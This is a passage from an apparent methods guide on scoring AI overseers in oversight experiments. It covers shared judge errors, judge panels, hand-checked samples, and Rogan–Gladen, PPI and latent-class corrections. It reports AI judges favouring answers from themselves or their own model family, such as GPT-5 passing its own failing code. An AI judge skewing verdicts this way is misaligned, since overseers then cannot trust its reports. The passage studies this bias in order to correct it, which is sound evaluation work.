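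Other studies show that a fixed standard does not always remove favouritism. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check. On programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when GPT-5 had written the program as when an unrelated model had. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so this ratio comes from few errors. Predicting how a program will behave is also closer to solving a problem than to comparing two answers. On simpler criteria, such as whether a text contains commas, the ratios for the twelve judges ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1.

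*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in models that process images as well as text. Giving the judge references changed the size of this bias in most cases but did not eliminate it.

Even with a reference, a judge can still share an overseer's errors. The judge may override the reference, as in the nerve palsy example. The judge and the overseer may both treat "the brainstem" as close enough to "the midbrain". If the reference comes from a language model, a judge that always follows it repeats that model's mistakes and rewards every overseer that shares them. The choice of model therefore matters as much for writing or repairing references as for judging.

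None of these studies measures *q* for a reference-based judge. Measuring it would require the overseer's verdict, the judge's label and a careful human decision on the same free-form answers. It would also require many answers, because good judges make few errors. If the judge's labels are 95% accurate, 500 answers would contain only about 25 errors, so an estimate of *q* near one half would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

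Until someone runs such a study, the accuracy of the labels is the best guide to how much shared errors could raise an overseer's score. The best judge on the main VerifyBench set was 95.9% accurate, so on similar answers, shared errors could add at most about four points. On the hard set, where the best judges were 87.9% accurate, the limit is about twelve points.

### Choosing a judge from another family

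Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 21 models check their own and one another's solutions on nine benchmarks, without reference answers. They measured how much more accurate the accepted solutions were than the full set. This gain was largest when the checker and the solver came from different families and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

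*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, also suggests that AI graders favor models from their own family. Its automatic grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less with human experts when grading capable OpenAI models. Agreement was also lower for capable models generally, because their work is harder to distinguish from that of human professionals, so family preference may not fully explain the result.

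Models from different developers can still make similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared the errors models made when choosing the better of two responses. On one dataset, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight models. Similar capability seems to have mattered more than a shared developer here, though the study includes only six leading models and cannot identify the cause.

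Avoiding the overseer or a closely related model as the judge is still sensible, but the judge's accuracy should come first. If a related judge's labels are 97% accurate and the overseer shares 80% of the judge's errors, the overseer's score will be 1.8 percentage points too high. If an unrelated judge's labels are 90% accurate and the overseer shares 30% of the errors, the score will be 4 points too low, which is a worse measurement even though the judge's errors are more independent.

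When two candidate judges are about equally accurate, an experimenter can compare how similar each is to the overseer. All three answer the experiment's questions without help, and the experimenter applies the free-form version of Goel and colleagues' formula to their answers. This measures shared beliefs rather than shared judging errors, so it is most informative for judges that often override their reference answers.

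### Why a panel helps less than its size suggests

A panel of judges removes many individual mistakes, but it cannot vote away an error that most of its members make. The *effective number of votes* is a common way to express this:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Independent judges give *k* effective votes, and judges with identical errors give one.

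Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. It would have been about 94% accurate if the models had erred independently, allowing for the difficulty of the items. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

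All nine models gave the same label on 319 items, but 29 of those labels were wrong, so even unanimous agreement was weak evidence that a label was correct. Kohli also tried methods that weight the judges or model their individual error rates, but these closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Methods that estimate error rates without human labels often assume independent errors, so their estimates can be wrong for panels like this one.

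The figure of two votes may not apply to equivalence judges. Kohli's models had no reference, and a third of the items came from those people disagreed on most. When all the models choose the same label against a narrow human majority, that label may reflect another defensible reading. Comparing a short answer with a reference usually leaves less room for interpretation.

Hossain and colleagues found somewhat less overlap in their main panel, where ten judges built from five small models gave about 3.5 effective votes. Three leading models from different providers gave only 1.4. More independent votes don't help if the added judges are much weaker. Adding small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the three leading models were still the most accurate panel on that dataset, at 93.3% against 91.5% for the mixed panel.

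Judges that share errors don't vote independently, so a significance test that treats their votes as independent can overstate the evidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 response pairs and tested whether ten judges preferred the better responses. In one category, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent was significant in 79% of samples, while a test that counted each pair once was significant in 52%. Only the first test was significant in 28% of samples in that category, 22% in a second, and at most 2% in two others. An experimenter can avoid this mistake by counting the judges' majority decision on each answer as one observation.

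Panels do improve labels in some settings. *X-Coder* (2026) used votes among candidate programs to decide what output a test should expect. Votes among two programs from each of two model families produced labels 2.64 points more accurate than votes among four programs from one family. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

For AI overseers, however, a panel can make the labels more accurate but the overseer's measured accuracy less reliable. The errors that survive a majority vote are the ones most models make, so an AI overseer is likely to make them too. In a constructed example, a single judge's labels are 90% accurate and the overseer shares half of the judge's errors, so the effects cancel and the overseer's measured accuracy is correct. A panel raises label accuracy to 93%, but the overseer shares 80% of the remaining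 errors, which makes its measured accuracy 4.2 points too high.

### Rules first, and people where the models agree

A rule such as exact match doesn't use any knowledge of the question's subject, so it cannot share a misconception with the overseer. In a pilot by Feng and colleagues, exact match accepted 67 of 115 correct answers and none of the 26 wrong ones. If a language model then reviews only the rejected answers, it cannot wrongly reject those 67. But it still reviews all 26 wrong answers, and it can accept any of them if it shares the overseer's misconception. Applying a rule first therefore mainly removes errors that lower the score and leaves most of the errors that raise it.

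A rule-based checker's errors can still cluster. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined a mathematics checker's verdicts on groups of eight answers that one model gave to the same question. The errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a group, so eight answers carried about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was highest for answer forms that need nontrivial parsing, such as fractions, roots and intervals. If several overseers answer each question, the margin of error should therefore be calculated with the question, not the individual answer, as the unit.

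A trained classifier does not protect against shared errors as well as a rule does. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. The judges applied written criteria to essays, dialogues and other texts, and a verdict counted as correct if it agreed with the human ratings. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model saved money but added at most 2.7 points of accuracy over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Some of the shared errors may reflect unstated conventions among the human raters.

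Human review can catch shared errors only if it includes items where the overseer and the label agree. In the third row of the table above, correcting the labels only where the two disagree would raise measured accuracy from 80% to 85%, while true accuracy would still be 80%.

A better use of experts is to review the cases where the judge and the overseer agree with each other but not with the reference. To find these cases, the experimenter has the judge answer each question without seeing the reference. In an answer task, the expert reviews every overseer answer that matches the judge's answer but conflicts with the reference. In a verdict task, the expert reviews every overseer verdict that fits the judge's answer but not the reference. Either the reference is wrong or the two models share a mistake, and another vote among similar models is poor evidence of which is true. The expert should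 see the competing answers in random order, without knowing which is the reference.

Because models tend to repeat their errors, a judge may make the same mistake when it answers alone, and its answer will then conflict with a correct reference. As with the earlier check of references, this does not reveal a mistake that the reference also contains. An expert will find such a mistake only by checking some of the items on which the overseer, the judge and the reference all agree.

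## Checking a sample by hand and correcting the estimate

An experimenter needs people to grade some of the answers to learn how often the scoring is wrong and in which direction. These human labels give estimates of Se and Sp for each protocol, which the experimenter can use to correct the measured accuracy. The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty, and with a poor judge it can add so much that the human labels are more useful on their own.

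### Does it match, or is it correct?

Human graders can check either whether an answer matches the reference or whether it is correct. Checking for a match is quicker and takes less expertise, but it cannot reveal errors in the reference, because the graders then rely on the same reference as the judge.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 92% of correct answers and 1% of incorrect ones match the reference, and that the judge accepts 97.5% of matching answers and 4% of the others. If 60% of an overseer's answers are correct, the measured accuracy is 56.0%. Graders who only compare answers with references will find the judge's error rates at judging matches, and correcting for those gives 55.6%, the share of answers that match the reference. This is slightly further from the true accuracy than the uncorrected score. Graders who decide whether each answer is correct will find Se = 0.90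 and Sp = 0.95, and correcting for these gives 60%.

Collecting both labels is best. The grader first decides whether the answer is correct, using any sources except the reference, and only then sees the reference and decides whether the answer matches it. The correctness labels give estimates of Se and Sp. The matching labels show whether a better judge or better references would help more.

Deciding whether answers to expert-level questions are correct takes an expert. To save time, the expert can check each question's reference once, since answers from every protocol are compared with the same reference. If the reference is right and no other answer is correct, an answer is correct exactly when it matches the reference, and a less specialized grader can judge the matches. Graders will still leave some answers undecided. The experimenter can score these first as all correct and then as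 all incorrect, and report both results.

### Drawing the sample

The sample should include accepted and rejected answers from every protocol. Without accepted answers, it would miss false matches. If the sample left out a protocol, the experimenter would have to use another protocol's error rates for it.

Within each group, the answers to check should be chosen at random, because a sample of difficult cases gives the wrong error rates. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, the same scorer had an F1 score of 0.67 on a sample weighted towards hard cases and 0.92 on a balanced sample.

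Checking the same questions under every protocol makes the comparison fairer because differences in difficulty cancel out. The same study did this for 300 pairs, each consisting of a model and a question about something that doesn't exist. According to the automatic scorer, models made unsupported claims 9.3 points more often after a prompt expressing confidence in their knowledge than after a neutral one. When a language model rated the same responses, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

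If the sampling rates differ between groups, the estimates need weights. In this constructed example, the judge has scored 500 answers from one protocol, and graders check 50 from each group.

| | Answers | Checked | Correct among those checked | Estimated correct in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 280 | 50 | 48 | 268.8 |
| **Rejected** | 220 | 50 | 10 | 44.0 |

The estimated accuracy is 312.8/500 = 62.6%, while the measured accuracy is 56%. Pooling the 100 checked answers without weights would give 58%. The judge's weighted sensitivity (Se) is 268.8/312.8 = 0.86, and its weighted specificity (Sp) is 176/187.2 = 0.94.

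Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, used datasets in which people had labelled every item, so they could see how close each sampling method came to the full result. They recommend the simplest version of this design, which is to group items by the automatic score, sample each group in proportion to its size and weight the results. With ten groups, the best further correction they tested reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5% in the main comparisons. Sampling some groups more heavily helped on some datasets, but it made the estimate worse when the judge was confident about items on which human labels varied, because those groups then received too few checks. An experimenter who trusts a judge's acceptances and checks only a handful of them runs the same risk.

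Their data covered preferences and whether cited evidence supported an answer, not whether an answer matched a reference. A judge that outputs only yes or no also sorts answers into just two groups, so there is less to gain from finer sampling.

### Grading without knowing the judge's decision

Graders who can see the judge's decision tend to agree with it, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product and film recommendation, reports this weakness in its own labelling form. Graders should also not know which protocol produced an answer, so the experimenter can show them only the question and the final answer, with answers from all protocols shuffled together.

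A single grader will miss defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people look for defects in 80 conversations with an automated food-ordering agent, without seeing the judge's scores. They agreed on 72 conversations (90%), but Cohen's kappa was only 0.61 because most conversations had no defect and were easy to agree on. One grader flagged 15 conversations and the other 9. In seven of the eight disagreements, one grader had caught a real defect that the other missed.

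Two people should grade each answer independently, and a third should settle disagreements. The report should give the first two graders' level of agreement before they discussed any answers, separately for accepted and rejected answers if there are enough of each.

The human labels must be compared with the judge's original decisions, not with those from a new run. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that rerunning a judge with identical instructions changed 5.5% of its labels. Three language models also judged the same 200 free-form answers, and their errors relative to a human grader differed in direction, so error rates measured for one judge can't be used for another.

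### From error rates to a corrected score

Measured accuracy equals (1 − Sp) + J × θ, where θ is the true accuracy. Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides and dividing by J gives

θ = (measured accuracy + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The table applies it to the earlier example of terse and polished answers. In that example, true accuracy is 55% under both protocols, Sp is 0.95, and Se is 0.85 for the terse answers and 0.97 for the polished ones.

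| | Terse answers | Polished answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured accuracy** | 49.0% | 55.6% |
| **Corrected with each protocol's own Se** | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| **Corrected with a pooled Se of 0.91** | 51.2% | 58.8% |

Correcting each protocol's score with that protocol's own error rates returns both scores to 55%. Using pooled rates instead increases the false gain from 6.6 points to almost 8, because the shared correction subtracts the same amount from both scores and then divides both by the same J, which enlarges any difference between them.

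In a verdict task, Se is the share of truly right verdicts that are scored as right, and Sp is the share of truly wrong verdicts that are scored as wrong. The earlier overseer is right 80% of the time and repeats all the label errors, which affect 10% of items, so measured accuracy is 90%. Every right verdict is scored as right, so Se is 1, but half of the wrong verdicts are also scored as right, so Sp is 0.5. The formula then gives (0.90 + 0.5 − 1)/(1 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.80, the true accuracy. The judge's error rates on the AI's answers can't replace these verdict error rates, because they don't show how often the overseer shares the judge's mistakes.

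The correction can produce impossible results when the sample is small. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, specificity on one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The correction also can't recover the true rate from a judge that gives every answer the same verdict. Zhang and colleagues describe an automatic check that reported no failures in 100 conversations, while human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. With no reported failures, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true rate.

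### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same human labels without estimating Se and Sp. It takes the judge's average score on all answers and adds the average difference (human label minus judge label) in the checked sample.

In another constructed example, the judge accepts 56% of a protocol's 500 answers, and graders check a simple random sample of 100. By chance, the sample contains 60 answers the judge accepted and 40 it rejected. The graders find 58 of the accepted answers and 8 of the rejected ones correct, or 66% of the sample. That is 6 points above the judge's 60%, so PPI adds 6 points to the judge's overall score of 56%, giving an estimate of 62%.

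| Method | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Human labels alone** | 66.0% |
| **Rogan–Gladen** | 61.1% |
| **PPI** | 62.0% |
| **PPI++** | 62.9% |

PPI++ starts from the human labels and decides how much to trust the judge:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. For yes-or-no labels, the best λ is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of rejected answers that are correct. Here that is 0.97 − 0.20 = 0.77. Accepted answers are overrepresented in the sample and are usually correct, so PPI++ lowers the human average from 66.0% to 62.9%.

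With this λ, PPI++ is the same calculation as the weighted average in the sampling example. The Rogan–Gladen formula also gives exactly that average when its error rates are weighted. An experimenter who has sampled every protocol can therefore correct the scores by weighting alone, and report Se and Sp to show how the judge erred.

PPI also works when the scoring gives partial credit, for which Se and Sp are not defined. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, adapts it to nine common significance tests and provides software for them. Arawjo warns against the usual practice of reporting high agreement between judge and humans and then testing the judge's raw scores. That practice produced the most false positives in the paper's simulations with numeric scores when agreement was almost perfect. One likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little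 noise, so even a small bias in favour of one condition becomes statistically significant. The software requires at least 15 human labels.

### Which correction to use

Two papers make opposite recommendations. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a random sample and many labels, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI. In the paper's simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

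Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the checked answers and the scored answers have different shares of correct ones. Suppose a team has labelled answers from an easier experiment, where 75% were correct, and wants to use them to correct the estimate for a new experiment where 50% are. Rogan–Gladen gives the right result if Se and Sp are the same in both experiments, but PPI doesn't, because the judge's average error depends on the share of answers that are correct.

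The recommendations differ because the papers assume different samples. If graders check a random sample of each protocol's own answers, the sample represents the answers being scored, and PPI++ or the equivalent weighted average is the better choice. Rogan–Gladen is for labels from a different set of answers, and it depends on Se and Sp being the same in both sets.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human choices between pairs of chatbot responses, with labels for a random tenth of each dataset. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The average 90% interval was 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen, which is almost useless, and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++. An ordinary interval from each dataset's 41 to 49 labels alone would have been at most about 0.26 wide, so judges this poor added nothing.

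### Reusing one sample for several protocols

Labelling answers from only one protocol and applying the measured error rates to every protocol would save a lot of money. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) took a similar approach in a study of scientific peer review. It used 164 pairs of items from different reviews to measure how well a model could tell whether the two items were similar, then used the result to correct the model's decisions on 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 pairs came from two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that the error rates also applied to such pairs, an assumption it calls plausible but untested.

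Fiedler tested this kind of reuse on the comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B described earlier, where the correct answers were known. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw scores** | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
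| **Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates** | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| **Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates** | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| **PPI++, separate samples** | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

Correcting with shared error rates made both comparisons worse than leaving them uncorrected. Separate rates removed most of the bias but made the biology interval too wide to use. PPI++ did best, although in biology it overstated Gemma's lead and its interval missed the true value. Sharing a sample is still unsafe with PPI++. Fiedler shows that removing the bias from a shared sample requires setting λ to 1/J, which turns PPI++ into Rogan–Gladen.

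Fiedler suggests estimating J separately for each model and sharing a sample only if the difference is small and its interval includes zero, but warns that this is no guarantee. In mathematics, sharing doubled the error even though the interval included zero. Equal values of J don't justify sharing either. Suppose one protocol has Se = 0.85 and Sp = 0.95, and another has Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.85. Both have J = 0.80, but at equal true accuracy the second's measured accuracy is 10 points higher. Comparing Se and Sp separately is safer, but it requires labels from every protocol, which leaves little reason to share a sample.

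### How many answers to check

The uncertainty in a corrected score comes from the limited number of answers and from the limited number of human labels. For Rogan–Gladen, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / J²

where *p* is the measured accuracy, *n* is the number of answers that only the judge scores, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers that people check. Scoring more answers with the judge shrinks only the first term. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, it can't remove the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Dividing by J² then magnifies everything, so halving J doubles the width of the interval even if nothing else changes.

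The variance of PPI++ behaves better. The formula that Chen and colleagues derive can be rearranged as

θ(1 − θ) × [ρ²/*N* + (1 − ρ²)/*m*], with ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *m* is the number that people check, and ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's decisions and the truth. If the judge is perfect, ρ² is 1 and every answer counts as if a person had checked it, but if the judge is useless, ρ² is 0 and only the human labels count. Arawjo advises using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers a judge with ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use.

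The next table gives approximate 95% margins of error for a hypothetical case. True accuracy is 60%, the judge alone scores 500 answers, and people check another 100, of which 60 are correct.

| Se | Sp | J | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ | 100 human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | ±5.5 points | ±4.8 points | ±9.6 points |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | ±8.1 points | ±6.2 points | ±9.6 points |
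| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 | ±11.8 points | ±7.4 points | ±9.6 points |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | ±19.1 points | ±8.6 points | ±9.6 points |

In this case, with Se and Sp equal, Rogan–Gladen is less precise than ignoring the judge when J is below about 0.78. Having the judge score more answers lowers this threshold, but Lee and colleagues prove that it cannot fall below about 0.71, however many the judge scores. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons reached the required accuracy.

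Comparing two protocols takes more checked answers than measuring one. Suppose each protocol has 500 answers, true accuracy is near 60%, and the experimenter wants to know the difference to within 10 points. PPI++ needs about 74 checked answers per protocol with the judge in the second row (J = 0.85) and about 154 with the judge in the last row. Without a judge, the experimenter needs to check 185 per protocol. Even checking all 500 answers in each protocol leaves a margin of error of about 6 points, so detecting a smaller gain requires more questions. Giving both protocols the same questions usually reduces the margin, because overseers tend to succeed and fail on the same ones.

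In practice, corrected estimates can be very imprecise. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* applied the Rogan–Gladen correction using 48 checked responses per condition. This changed a measured difference of 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Rating every response instead gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

Getting an interval less than 0.1 wide can take many more labels than the 200 or so that Lee and colleagues report. Their figure is for a judge with an Se of 0.9 and an Sp of 0.7 that accepts 30% of answers. A judge with that Sp would accept 30% of answers even if none were correct, so the estimate is about zero, and cutting the interval off at zero makes it shorter. If the judge accepted 50%, their formula would give a width of about 0.21 with 200 labels, and reaching 0.1 would take almost 900.

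They also give a rule for dividing the labels between correct and incorrect answers:

*m*₀ ≈ *m*₁ × (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

With *p* = 0.56, Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.95, this means checking about 64 correct answers and 36 incorrect ones out of 100. The rule puts more labels where errors affect the score most. To apply it, Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten correct and ten incorrect answers. A pilot that small is unreliable, since a judge with Se = 0.90 will accept all ten correct answers about a third of the time. Experimenters also can't tell which answers are correct before checking them, so they can only choose how many to sample from those the judge accepted and those it rejected.

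Reusing the pilot labels in the final estimate also makes its confidence intervals less reliable. When Liu and colleagues tested a method that used a pilot to decide where to sample, its ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94% of the time. Fixing the sample sizes in advance is simpler for most oversight experiments.

When several overseers answer each question, a *bootstrap* can draw whole questions at random with replacement, keep all the answers and labels for each, and recalculate the corrected scores. Repeating this thousands of times gives an interval for each protocol's score, for the difference between the protocols and for the PGR.

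### Modelling the graders with a regression

A regression can estimate the judge's bias and the difference between protocols together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose this approach at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Applied to an oversight experiment in which people and the judge grade the same answers, their model would be

log-odds of acceptance = overall level + grader + protocol + (grader × protocol) + question

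The grader term measures whether the judge is stricter or more lenient than people in general. The combined term measures whether that difference changes from one protocol to another, which creates a false gain. The question term accounts for differences in question difficulty. The method is Bayesian, so each effect comes with a range of plausible values. It can also pull estimates for graders with few labels towards their group's average, which makes extreme results from small samples less likely.

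All the examples in the paper use simulated data. In one, a standard measure of agreement between graders was below zero. Agreement rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average strictness, so most of the disagreement came from some graders giving consistently lower scores. A reader could not have told this apart from serious disagreement about quality using the agreement figure alone.

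For yes-or-no scoring, the grader term can be small even when the judge makes many errors, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a judge made 16 errors in one direction and 8 in the other, which shifted the overall rate by only 4 points. Modelling only the judge's decisions, with the human correctness label and its combination with protocol as predictors, avoids this and gives Se and Sp for each protocol. This is worth the effort with many protocols or graders, but for two protocols with 100 labels each, the weighted average is easier to check.

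### What to report

Readers need enough detail to reproduce the scoring. If the judge is a language model, they need to know the exact version, the date, the full prompt and settings, and whether the judge was given the whole response or only the final answer. If it is a script, they need to know the version, the extraction settings and the numerical tolerance. Gupta and Joshi also recommend auditing the references and releasing the judge's individual decisions, which would let readers try a different correction.

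The report should state how many answers could not be scored under each protocol and explain how it treated them. *Wrong and More Confident* is a good model. It reports that, of 45,600 planned responses, 133 were cut off before completion and 65 were lost to errors. It notes that these were spread evenly across conditions and counts none of them as wrong.

The report should describe how the experimenters drew the human-graded sample, what question the graders answered, what they could see and how often they agreed. It should also give the number of correct and incorrect answers that the judge accepted and rejected under each protocol, because an estimate of Se = 0.95 is much less precise when it comes from 20 correct answers than from 200. Fiedler adds that authors should name the correction, state whether protocols shared a sample, and explain which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover.

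Raw and corrected scores should appear side by side. The main table could look like the one below, which covers the terse and polished protocols, with 500 answers each and PPI++ margins based on a random sample of 100.

| | Terse answers | Polished answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers scored** | 500 | 500 | |
| **Answers checked by hand** | 100 | 100 | |
| **Se** | 0.85 | 0.97 | |
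| **Sp** | 0.95 | 0.95 | |
| **Raw accuracy** | 49.0% ± 4.4 | 55.6% ± 4.4 | 6.6 ± 6.2 points |
| **Corrected accuracy** | 55.0% ± 6.8 | 55.0% ± 5.5 | 0.0 ± 8.8 points |

The raw scores alone would support a statistically significant gain for the polished protocol. The corrected scores show no gain, but the true difference could still be several points in either direction.

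## Estimating error rates without human labels

A *latent class model* is used to estimate judges' error rates without hand-checking. Several imperfect judges score the same answers, and each judge's error rates are inferred from the pattern of agreement. The model is called "latent" because nobody observes whether each answer truly matches the reference. Medical and veterinary researchers have long used such models to evaluate diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. The models are harder to justify for equivalence judges because these judges tend to make the same mistakes.

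### How agreement can reveal error rates

In this constructed example, three judges score 2,000 answers. A accepts 59% of them, B 62% and C 46%. Suppose the judges err independently, so A's mistakes make B's no more or less likely. Any agreement between two judges beyond chance then arises only because both respond to whether the answer matches the reference.

| Pair | Both accept | Expected if verdicts were unrelated | Excess |
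|---|---|---|---|
| **A and B** | 0.5170 | 0.3658 | 0.1512 |
| **A and C** | 0.4010 | 0.2714 | 0.1296 |
| **B and C** | 0.3860 | 0.2852 | 0.1008 |

If θ is the share of answers that match, the excess for A and B equals θ(1 − θ) × J_A × J_B, and the other pairs follow the same pattern. Multiplying A's two excesses and dividing by the third leaves only A's acceptance gap and θ:

θ(1 − θ) × J_A² = 0.1512 × 0.1296 / 0.1008 = 0.1944

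Separating the two requires one more equation, based on how all three judges' verdicts vary together. For each answer, subtract each judge's acceptance rate from its verdict (1 or 0), and multiply the three results. The average of these products is −0.0181, which equals θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) × J_A × J_B × J_C. Solving the equations gives θ = 0.60 and acceptance gaps of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60. Combining these values with the acceptance rates gives Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.95 for A, 0.90 and 0.80 for B, and 0.70 and 0.90 for C.

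*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives these equations and notes that two judges are generally too few. Even with three, a mirror-image solution fits the data equally well. In that solution, only 40% of answers match and every judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. The experimenter has to rule this out by assuming the judges are better than chance.

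The model can also improve on a majority vote. In the example, a majority vote would reject all 63 answers that only A accepts, although about 34 of them match the reference.

### Two classic models and their assumptions

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the method for errors in patient records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It works for any number of categories. The algorithm starts with a rough guess of each item's true category, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates as if that guess were right. It then uses those rates to update the probability of each category for each item, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

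The model assumes that raters err independently given an item's true category, and that each rater's error rates are the same for every item in a category. A correct answer in an unusual notation violates both assumptions, because every judge is more likely to reject it.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different disease rates. Two tests have four possible combinations of results, so each population gives three independent proportions. The six proportions from both populations are enough to estimate the six unknowns, which are Se and Sp for each test and the disease rate in each population.

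Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a culture had confirmed, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The agreement is reassuring, but both tests measured a skin reaction, and Hui and Walter had argued that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The data also can't test the assumptions, because they provide only six proportions to estimate six unknowns.

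An oversight experimenter could treat two protocols as the two populations. The method would then fail if overseers were equally accurate under both. It would also need each judge to have the same Se and Sp under both protocols. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of livestock disease, describes this condition as difficult to meet even for blood tests. Equivalence judges are less likely to meet it, because their error rates vary with the length, style and difficulty of the answers. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which a judge's sensitivity to successful runs by web agents fell from 0.84 for the shortest third to 0.18 for the longest.

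When judges' error rates differ even slightly between protocols, Hui and Walter's method can give less accurate estimates than the raw scores. Suppose overseers are right 40% of the time alone and 60% of the time after a debate. Two judges err independently with Sp = 0.95, but both have Se = 0.90 on the unaided answers and 0.95 on the debate answers. The raw scores are 39% and 59%, each one point too low. Hui and Walter's method returns 33% and 55%, which are seven and five points too low. Fitting a separate model to each protocol avoids assuming equal error rates across protocols, but requires at least three judges.

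### What free-form answers change

In Dawid and Skene's model, raters choose from a fixed list of categories, but free-form answers don't come with such a list. An experimenter can create one by reducing each answer to "matches the reference" or "does not match". Alternatively, the experimenter can drop the reference, have a judge compare the overseers' answers with one another, and treat each group of equivalent answers as a category. The overseers are then the raters, and the model estimates which answer is right from which overseers agree.

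The first method estimates how often the overseer agrees with the reference, which can differ from its true accuracy when some references are wrong. Suppose an overseer answers 100 questions, 10 of which have a wrong reference. It correctly answers 70 of the 90 questions with correct references and 8 of the other 10, and it repeats the reference's mistake on one of the remaining two. Its true accuracy is 78%. Three judges that compare answers with the reference perfectly will all accept the same 71 answers, so the model will estimate an accuracy of 71% and no judge errors. Measured against the truth, the judges' Se is only 70/78, or 0.90. The model cannot detect these errors because all three judges use the same reference and therefore reject the same eight correct answers. If the judges instead override the reference because of a shared belief, the model will treat that belief as correct.

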